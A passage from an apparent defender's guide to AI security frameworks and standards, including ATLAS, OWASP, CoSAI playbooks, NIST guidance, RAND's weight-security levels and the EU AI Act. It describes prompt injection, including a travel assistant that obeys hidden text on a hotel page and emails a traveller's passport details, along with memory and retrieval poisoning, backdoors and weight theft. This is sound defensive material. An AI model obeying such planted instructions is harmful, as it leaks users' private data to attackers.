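CyberDefenders calls the two AI tactics a blind spot for most security teams and advises them to record model queries, prompts and tool calls. This is good advice, but as the second step shows, logging can't cover every technique in the grid. When an attack uses a technique that logging misses, the team has to catch it before or after the part it can't see.

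ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in September 2025. By May 2026 it had about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 35 mitigations. MITRE now publishes a release every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so a team that cites ATLAS in a procedure should include the release number.

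More techniques also take longer to read, so MITRE added a maturity filter. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. An analyst with little time can start with the realized techniques, while a red team will also want the demonstrated ones. CoSAI's approved paper wrongly describes ATLAS as documenting more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments". The labels show that some of them had worked only in research.

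ATLAS had 26 mitigations in 2025, so CoSAI's main complaint, that it lacks countermeasures, was too strong even then. But the complaint is partly right, because ATLAS mitigations are general measures, and an analyst needs to know what to look for and what to do next. MITRE's count for September 2025 included no detection strategies, while ATT&CK has hundreds. The new playbooks that Cunningham and Dotter describe help teams imitate attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, so they are more useful to a red team than to someone handling an incident.

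The free catalogue AIDEFEND fills part of the gap. The software index Ecosyste.ms describes it as a collection of defences linked to threats in ATLAS, the OWASP lists and MAESTRO, a method for analysing threats to AI agents. An architect can look up an ATLAS technique and find possible defences. Help Net Security's *AIDEFEND* reports that the catalogue's creator, Lee, was considering playbooks for areas such as agentic AI. The project appears to depend heavily on one person, so a company should check that an entry is up to date before relying on it.

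ATLAS can also help an architect decide where to put a control. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without constant human oversight. The center matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. If several attacks need the agent to run a command, requiring approval for commands obstructs all of them, whereas a control on one entry point leaves the others open.

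### ATT&CK and D3FEND for everything around the model

Many attacks on AI systems begin with a stolen password or an unpatched server. ATT&CK covers those steps, and security teams already commonly label their alerts with its technique numbers. The current version, 20, came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques, 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks. A detection strategy outlines how to recognise a technique, and an analytic turns that outline into logic for one platform, such as Windows. MITRE introduced this arrangement in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) called it the most significant change in version 18. An analyst can therefore get much closer to a working detection rule from ATT&CK than from ATLAS.

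ATT&CK and ATLAS also overlap more than they used to. 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese news report, that version 20 of ATT&CK includes prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. CoSAI's judgement that ATT&CK needs ATLAS beside it still holds for attacks on the model itself, such as copying it through queries. But a security operations team can now start with ATT&CK for some attacks on agents, without first learning ATLAS.

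Teams often show their coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the grid with a colour on each technique they have a detection rule for. This can mislead, because a rule that recognises one outdated tool gets the same colour as a rule that catches nearly every variant. CTID's *Blog Posts* describe a method that also measures how fully a team has implemented its detections and how good they are. For an AI system, the simplest test is to have the red team carry out the technique and see whether an alert appears.

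D3FEND groups countermeasures by purpose, such as hardening a system, detecting an intruder, isolating part of a network or evicting the attacker, and links them to the attacks in ATT&CK. In the draft, CoSAI assigned it only to the three kinds of architect. That makes sense for design work, but someone handling an incident could also use the entries on isolation and eviction. If an attacker has taken over an agent's account, for example, D3FEND can help with the account and the network, but the defender needs ATLAS or AIDEFEND to deal with the text that misled the agent.

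NIST's classification of attacks is useful to architects and security operations mainly for its vocabulary. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102, and uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" for the systems it covers, so a search for the old title, which contains "AI", could miss it. Until the new edition is final, the 2025 edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues is the one to cite.

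### Dividing the OWASP list by entry

Nearly every function gets the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, so it is better to assign individual entries than the whole list. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (2026)是什麼？* (chichi0513, 2026) lists the ten entries of the current edition. The last column below suggests who should act first and isn't part of OWASP's list.

| Entry in the 2026 edition | What goes wrong | Who acts first |
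|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input makes the model depart from its developer's intentions | Security operations |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data | Security operations |
| 3. Excessive agency | The system has more permissions than its task needs | Security architect |
| 4. Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or component brings in a flaw | Security architect |
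| 5. Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data or the model | Data scientists |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Someone uses up computing power or a paid quota | IT operations |
| 7. Misinformation | People rely on false output | Service operations |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | The system reveals its hidden instructions or other background text | Service architect |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store of documents that the model searches has a flaw | IT architect |
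| 10. Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | Software developers |

Dividing the list this way gives an analyst two entries to turn into detection rules and an architect two to settle before launch. The division isn't exact, because prompt injection is also a design problem. An architect can restrict what an injected instruction can do by limiting the agent's tools.

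The order and numbering of the list changed in 2026. Constantin reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Unbounded consumption, tenth in the 2025 edition, is now sixth. Labels should include the year, because "LLM06" on an incident ticket could refer to an agent with too many permissions or to an unexpectedly large bill, depending on the ticket's date.

The current edition was hard to find for a while. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, checked OWASP's website on 5 and 12 August 2026. The new edition was already on a resources page, but the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. OWASP (2026) announced the new edition in a press release on 2 September. Anyone who saved the list from the main page in August may have the 2025 edition, so it is worth checking.

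OWASP also has a Top 10 for agentic applications, first published in December 2025. Its entries include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its identity. In *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, Utter (2026) recommends using both lists, saying that the LLM list covers the model layer and the agentic list covers the execution layer, where the system acts. Utter writes for A10 Networks, which sells protection for AI applications. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since the LLM list includes excessive agency, which concerns what a system may do.

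The choice between the LLM list and the agentic list depends on the system. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the LLM list is enough to start with, and defenders mostly need records of prompts and answers. For an assistant that reads and sends mail, defenders also need a record of each tool it called, the account it used and anything it stored in its memory. The agentic list explains why those records matter.

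CoSAI is still right that OWASP's list covers only LLMs, but the OWASP AI Exchange covers AI systems more broadly, so an insurer whose pricing model isn't an LLM should use that. The complaint about poor links to other frameworks is weaker now that OWASP has published its crosswalk.

### Playbooks for handling an incident

CoSAI's sharpest finding in 2025 was that security teams had no procedures for incidents involving AI. It set about supplying some itself. The AI incident response framework that CoSAI (2025) announced on 18 November 2025 contains playbooks for five situations, which CoSAI lists in an article about it:

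- Training data poisoning.
- Prompt injection through several channels, such as chat and email.
- Memory injection, in which an attacker plants false records in what an agent remembers.
- Poisoning of the documents that a model retrieves to answer questions.
- Abuse of cloud credentials through server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request to an address that outsiders can't reach.

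Each playbook covers detection, triage (deciding how serious the incident is), containment and recovery. The framework also describes five common designs, from a simple LLM application to agents that retrieve documents. For each design, CoSAI lists the components, the ATLAS techniques that apply to them, and countermeasures. A team can find the design closest to its own system and read only that part.

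Suppose someone has slipped a false refund policy into the documents that a shop's assistant consults. A team adapting the playbook on poisoned documents might complete the four stages like this:

1. Detection: an alert appears when refunds that cite one document rise sharply.
2. Triage: the analyst checks who added the document, when, and how many customers received an answer based on it.
3. Containment: the analyst removes the document from the search index and suspends automatic refunds, but leaves the assistant running for other questions.
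4. Recovery: the team restores the correct policy, repeats the questions that produced wrong answers, and contacts the customers affected.

Security teams still need to add local details to CoSAI's playbooks, although CoSAI describes them as ready for immediate use. A step such as "suspend automatic refunds" works only if a switch exists, the analyst on duty can operate it, and someone has authorized analysts in advance to use it. The company also needs to rehearse the step, ideally with the red team playing the attacker.

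The five playbooks leave out at least one attack that CoSAI warns about, copying a model through queries. A company that sells access to its own model will have to write its own playbook for this attack, with detection based on the ATLAS techniques and containment based on query limits.

### A shorter selection

A defender who has the current versions can manage with far fewer documents than the draft assigned. This table leaves out auditors because they mostly need laws, standards and evidence.

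| Job function | Start with | What to produce from it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | The Govern function of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | A written decision on who may shut down an AI system, and when |
| Security architect | ATLAS, with AIDEFEND for possible defences; the OWASP agentic list if the system uses tools | A diagram of likely attacks, with controls at the chokepoints |
| Security operations | CoSAI's playbooks; ATT&CK and ATLAS for detection | Detection rules and a rehearsed procedure for each likely incident |
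| Red team | ATLAS techniques marked "demonstrated" or "realized"; both OWASP lists | Test results that show which attacks raised an alert |

In a small company, one person may perform several of these functions. That person should begin with the playbooks and with deciding who may shut the system down, because an attack could come before the diagram is finished.

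## Choosing frameworks for model developers

A model developer can remove poisoned examples from the training data, retrain the model or withdraw it, which most defenders can't do. It also has more to protect, because it holds the training data, the weights and the systems that run the training. Its mistakes also reach every customer. If a backdoor gets into a model that 500 companies rent, all 500 have it, and none of them can inspect the weights.

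Developers therefore need guidance on how to build a model securely, how strongly to guard the weights, how to let customers check the copy they receive, and how to limit harmful use. General sources such as the AI Controls Matrix's guidance for model providers and NIST's planned overlay for developers help with some of this, but several other documents address these problems directly.

### Extending secure software development to models

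NIST's main guide for people who build models is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), also known as SP 800-218A. It adapts NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. It is "dual-use" if it could also help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon.

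Conventional secure development concentrates on who may change source code, who reviews it and how to test it. Models need more than this because their behaviour depends largely on data and on weights that nobody wrote by hand. Booth and colleagues therefore added a practice of checking the integrity of training data before using it. They also added six tasks. Three belong to that practice, and the others are to protect the data, protect the weights, and monitor development systems for suspicious activity. They kept many of the original tasks and added notes on how these apply to AI.

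Each task has a priority and a code. For example, "PS.1.3.R2" is the second recommendation under task PS.1.3. A developer also needs to consult the original framework, because the AI version contains only the additions to it.

NIST wrote the guide for three kinds of organisation:

- AI model producers develop their own models. Most of the new tasks fall to them.
- AI system producers build software on a model. They should verify where the model came from, check that nobody has altered it, and scan it for malicious content before using it.
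- AI system acquirers buy the finished product. They can use the guide's vocabulary to agree with suppliers who performs each task and how each party will prove it.

The guide doesn't cover deployment or operation. A developer that runs its model for customers over the internet is also a defender, and needs playbooks and detection rules as well.

### One task in practice

Task PS.1.3, which has high priority, is to protect the weights from unauthorised access and modification. Suppose a company of 40 people has trained a model that translates contracts, and sells access to it online. The company could carry out the task's four recommendations like this:

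1. Keep the weights separate from the training data. The company uses two storage accounts, and no single password opens both.
2. Monitor the weights continuously. An alert appears whenever someone copies the file, and a program recalculates the file's hash every hour. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so changing even one weight produces a different hash.
3. Give people and programs only the access they need. The software that answers customers can load the weights. The linguists who test the translations can send text to the model but can't open the file.
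4. Add further measures in proportion to the risk. The company encrypts the file and requires two people to approve any copy. It rejects an air gap, meaning a complete separation from outside networks, because customers have to reach the model.

This also produces a list of permissions, a log of hashes and a record of approvals, which serve as evidence. Under a related task, Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights.

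The fourth recommendation is the hardest to apply. The company can't tell from "in proportion to the risk" whether two approvals are enough or whether it needs guards and its own data centre. It first has to decide which attackers it wants to stop.

### RAND's security levels for weights

The research organisation RAND published a scale for that decision in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee out of a password to a military takeover of the building. RAND interviewed 32 experts and estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

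| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; compliance with NIST's SSDF; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that hinders copying of the weights; several people's approval for sensitive access; NIST SP 800-171; two independent layers of security |
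| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; FedRAMP High; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; protection equivalent to that for top-secret information; eight independent layers |

SP 800-171 contains NIST's requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and FedRAMP High is a strict US government baseline for cloud services. Confidential computing protects data inside the processor while a program is using it, even from the machine's administrators.

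A limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 27 minutes. Under a limit of one megabyte per second, copying them would take 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

The same limit doesn't stop someone from describing a new training method in conversation. RAND's separate report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting it. The levels for weights also don't cover data poisoning, so RAND's levels can't replace SP 800-218A. A developer could reach SL4 and still train on data that an attacker had altered.

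The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. A developer can use SL1 and SL2 as a fairly reliable worklist, and SL4 and SL5 as informed estimates. The translation company might aim for SL2 and then add the SL3 measures against insiders, because RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

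Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest security level, in March 2026. It is an overlay, a set of changes to an existing list of controls, here NIST's SP 800-53. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their design puts the weights in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. The draft concentrates on measures that take years, such as constructing buildings and adding security features to chips, so that leading developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who don't necessarily endorse the whole draft. The translation company can ignore it, but a developer planning a data centre for frontier models, the most capable of their time, needs to consider it early because a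 shielded building can't be added later.

Some developers will prefer to stay with general security documents. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends protecting unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an approximate equivalent such as SP 800-172, or the SP 800-53 baseline for high-impact systems. The Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes and lets each organisation decide how far to go, whereas the baseline lists specific controls, so two developers could both follow the recommendation and end up with very different protection.

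### Signing models and recording where they came from

A customer who downloads a model needs to know that it is the one the developer released. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers supply hashes or digital signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, and sign later changes too. A signature works in three steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of the model's files.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has.
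3. The customer computes the hash of the copy they received and checks it against the signature, using the developer's public key. If anyone has changed the files since the developer signed them, the check fails.

A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. If an attacker poisons the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model and every customer's signature check will succeed. In the SolarWinds break-in, attackers likewise tampered with the software before the company signed it.

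Provenance records cover what happened before the signature. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the libraries and pipelines that produced a model and the origin of its data, and noting which data have no known origin. Suppose the translation company learns that someone has tampered with a public collection of contracts. Good records would let it find and retrain every model that used the collection, instead of having to suspect all its models.

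The records will have gaps because developers can't track every aspect of how training produces the weights. Booth and colleagues recommend documenting the parts that secure development practices don't cover. An application developer should ask for this documentation as well as the signature.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is trying to extend this kind of check to a model's output. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, describes a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, and this caught one rare, harmless fault. That shows the method can work on live traffic, though it hasn't yet been used against a known attack.

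### NIST's draft on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually known as AI 800-1, addresses misuse that secure weights and valid signatures don't prevent, such as a paying customer using a model to plan an attack. According to TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the guidance is mainly for a model's initial developer. It covers anticipating threats, testing the model, monitoring its use and disclosing problems. The second draft also adds guidance for other companies in the supply chain, a change the Center for AI Policy welcomed in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

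AI 800-1 is still a draft, with no known final version as of early December 2026. NIST published the second version in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to its announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists it as "processing consultation" from that date. Developers can use the draft to organise their testing, but they should cite it as "second public draft, January 2025" and shouldn't tell customers that they comply with a NIST standard on misuse.

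### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they do

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own tier, ASL-3. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls for the models' weights. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access, and allows only pre-approved software on employees' devices. The company says it has tried to "broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. Readers can't tell from that wording whether an outside assessor has checked these ten controls.

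ASL-3 covers most attackers who don't work for a state. It excludes states that target Anthropic with new methods of attack, and also "sophisticated insiders". That term is misleading because Anthropic applies it to any insider, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the two levels are not equivalent despite their similar names.

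The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this version, from April 2026, recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could enable serious misuse. This level is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. However, under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can accept a different level if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A customer therefore can't assume that every such model has Level 2+ protection.

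The leading companies' actual security levels aren't public, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights. Outsiders can only estimate them, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3.

Protecting the weights also doesn't prevent all unauthorised use. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an API key, a password that lets software query a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, though nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access remained possible for several weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A customer assessing a developer should ask who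 can query its unreleased models as well as who can copy them.

### Training, fine-tuning and publishing

Which documents a developer can drop depends on what it does with the model:

| Document or measure | Training a frontier model | Fine-tuning an open model | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Use all of it | Use the tasks on data, acquired models and testing | Drop the monitoring of confidentiality after release |
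| RAND's levels | Choose a level by likely attacker | Drop for the original weights; consider for the new ones | Use until release, then drop |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Use if a state is a likely attacker | Drop | Drop after release |
| Signing and provenance | Sign every release | Verify the original, then record the changes | Sign every release and publish the hashes |
| AI 800-1 | Use as a draft | Mostly drop, unless the changes make serious misuse easier | Use before release |

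A company that fine-tunes an open model has no reason to guard the original weights, since anyone can download them, but it may need to guard the new ones. For example, a model that a hospital fine-tunes on patients' letters could reveal what the letters said. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping track of models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people who are already allowed to see that data. The hospital should also test the model again after each round of training. It can't inspect how the original developer trained the model, so scanning and testing the download matter more for the hospital than for a company that trained its own model.

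A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer needs to keep them secret but still needs to protect their integrity. SP 800-218A recommends monitoring the confidentiality of weights "for closed models only" but monitoring their integrity for every model. Signatures become more important after publication because copies will circulate on websites that the developer doesn't control.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the old one, limit the number of queries or cut off a dangerous user. It therefore has to test for misuse before release, and until it has decided to publish, it should protect the weights as if they would stay secret.

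### How far the developer's duty extends

Developers accept that the theft of model weights can be a matter of public concern. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classifies the theft of the most advanced models' weights as a critical safety incident. The disagreement is over how much a single company must do to prevent it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 across the industry once models can automate the work of large research teams. But Anthropic won't commit to that level alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to build stronger protection while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place in time.

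The argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't protect anyone else's weights. But the company's own weights are worth stealing whatever its competitors do, and customers and the public can't rely much on a promise that depends on competitors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that SL3 isn't designed to stop states, the attackers with the greatest resources.

The dates in Anthropic's own roadmap strengthen that objection, because models that need SL4 could arrive before the protection does. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for hardening its internal systems is 1 July 2027, though it hopes to finish early. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated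 environments soon, but it had put little work into the matching physical security.

Developers and their customers have a similar dispute over prompt injection. Suppose a travel company builds an assistant on a model rented from a developer. A hotel's web page contains hidden instructions for the assistant to email the traveller's passport details to a stranger, and the assistant sends them.

The travel company can argue that the model is at fault because it followed a stranger's instructions, that other products built on it may have the same weakness, and that only the developer can retrain it. The developer can answer that the travel company chose to let the assistant read web pages, open passport records and email anyone. It can add that granting such permissions is a known risk because models can confuse instructions with other text. That defence is weaker if the developer advertised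 the model for exactly this kind of work.

Developers are also reluctant to guarantee results. Anthropic says it can't promise how effective its defenses will be against future attempts to steal its models or bypass their safeguards, because attackers keep adapting. That is a fair reason not to promise perfect resistance, but developers should still test their models and tell customers about known weaknesses.

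SP 800-218A supports dividing the responsibility. Booth and colleagues link OWASP's entry on prompt injection to tasks such as threat modelling and careful handling of inputs and outputs, but to none of the tasks on training data. This suggests they see prompt injection largely as a software design problem. But they also recommend training and testing models on examples of attacks, covering model flaws in the vulnerability disclosure policy, and telling users about a model's limitations.

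The travel company can find out more by repeating the attack in a test account with the developer's recommended settings. If the model still obeys the hidden text, the company should report it to the developer as a model weakness. A contract may determine who pays for the damage. The company doesn't need to wait for a new model to stop the assistant from emailing strangers, and can do so that same afternoon.

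## Choosing laws, standards and evidence for regulators and auditors

Regulators and auditors need requirements that an outsider can check and evidence that they can compare between firms. They run no controls on the system themselves, so advice on configuring an assistant is of limited use to them. They protect people like the traveller whose passport details went to a stranger. That traveller can't repeat the attack in a test account and probably doesn't know which company made the model.

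If the travel company reports that its assistant obeyed hidden instructions in 3 of 200 scripted attacks, an auditor can ask for the scripts and run them again. The auditor can't check a statement that the company takes prompt injection seriously. A regulator can also compare the test result with another company's, provided both used the same attacks.

### Regulators, external auditors and compliance officers

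A regulator enforces the law and can compel a company to hand over evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can obtain a provider's documentation and training data, and in some circumstances its source code. Regulators therefore start from the legal text and ask what evidence would show a breach.

An external auditor checks a company against criteria agreed in advance and issues an opinion or a certificate. The company usually pays the auditor, and the contract determines what the auditor can see. Auditors start from a standard because a law rarely contains enough detail to test against.

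An internal compliance officer works for the company, turns legal duties into instructions for engineers, and collects the evidence that regulators and auditors will ask for. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers four responsibilities that providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A compliance officer fits best under support and monitoring, and an internal auditor under assurance. If one person does both jobs, they will be checking evidence they collected themselves.

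### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the Act applies to high-risk systems. Its fifth paragraph, which European Commission's *Article 15* gives in full, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning;
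- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Prompt injection isn't on the list by name, though it fits under inputs designed to make a model err.

The article sets no minimum level of security. Under Article 13, providers must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they have tested the system, but neither article specifies how to measure cybersecurity. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity. Two providers could therefore run very different tests and both claim to comply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these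 provisions.

The provider of a high-risk system must meet Article 15. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, misleadingly extends this duty to deployers. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take the security measures, and Article 16 makes them responsible for compliance. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. An auditor of a hospital that bought its triage tool should ask for the monitoring records, and should not fault the hospital for having no poisoning tests of its own.

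None of this is enforceable yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 is the new date for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The old date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 is the date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

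Many guides still give the old date. Until the new dates arrive, an auditor can assess whether a company is ready for Article 15, but shouldn't report a gap as a breach of it.

Article 55 has applied to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

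"Adequate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", but the preamble narrows it a little by mentioning model theft and the protection of weights. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that providers should document their adversarial testing, which their own staff or independent outsiders may carry out. A regulator who wants a finer scale than "adequate" could use RAND's security levels, though they have no legal force in the EU.

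A company that only builds a product on one of these models has no duties under Article 55, but it may have duties under Article 15 if the product is high-risk.

### The cybersecurity standard is still a draft

A harmonised standard would settle much of the vagueness. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary. The company doesn't have to come up with its own interpretation, and inspectors can apply the same criteria to everyone.

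The relevant document for the security part of Article 15 is CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), known as prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC sent the draft out for comment on 7 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. That date may slip, because the same entry lists August 2025 as the due date for the comment stage.

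The wider programme is also late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) says CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The missing standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. To save time, the two bodies may skip the final vote if the comment stage ends well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they would then address the comments in the next version. Auditors should expect a second edition soon after the first.

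The contents list shows how the finished standard might work. The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in Article 15. Further clauses cover tests, acceptance criteria and documentation. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in writing. The draft doesn't cover conventional IT security, so an inspector needs other evidence that, for example, nobody can log in to the training servers with a stolen password.

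Two of the draft's definitions could confuse a reader used to other frameworks. In the draft, a "control" is a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. "Data poisoning" is broader than in the Act, where it refers to manipulating the training data. The draft also includes data that the model uses or retrieves while running, such as a false refund policy planted among the documents of a shop's AI assistant.

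Digital Policy Alert records that one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for AI providers, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* mentions cybersecurity among the subjects EN 18286 addresses, but the standard concerns how a provider organises its work, so a provider shouldn't present it as proof that a model meets Article 15.

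General-purpose models have no harmonised standard, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for one. Their providers can use the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the code gives no presumption of conformity.

The people who write these standards will largely decide how much security is enough, but outsiders have trouble following their work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The German standards body, DIN, charges at least €149.80 for the draft (*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026).

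### ETSI's baseline and the UK code

An auditor who needs a finished European security standard today can download *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) for free. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published it as EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

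The standard grew out of the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, and earlier guidelines by British and American security agencies. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the government planned to update the code to match the standard. A company that already follows the code should have little new to do, but an auditor should cite the ETSI standard because its wording is more exact.

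ETSI divides the supply chain into five groups:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System operators deploy it and maintain it, for themselves or for a client.
- Data custodians control who may use the data, and protect its integrity.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected entities are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly.

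ETSI names the groups with the main responsibility for twelve of the principles. Developers are named for all twelve, system operators for eleven and data custodians for three. End-users have hardly any duties beyond protecting sensitive data, and affected entities have none.

ETSI notes that under the AI Act, developers can be providers, and system operators can be deployers, or providers "if they make changes to the system". That condition is too broad to rely on, because under Article 25 only some changes make an operator a provider.

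In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an auditor has to check which word each provision uses. System operators "shall" log what users and the system do but only "should" analyse the logs, so a company that never looks at its logs can still meet the logging requirement. Developers "shall" test every system before release, but using independent testers is only recommended.

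EN 304 223 doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard on its page, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, expects the standard to make audit evidence easier to produce and to give buyers a common baseline for contracts. Both expectations are reasonable, but the companion document on assessing conformity was still in development in January 2026, so auditors may at first differ in how strictly they interpret the same provision.

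### What binds companies in the United States

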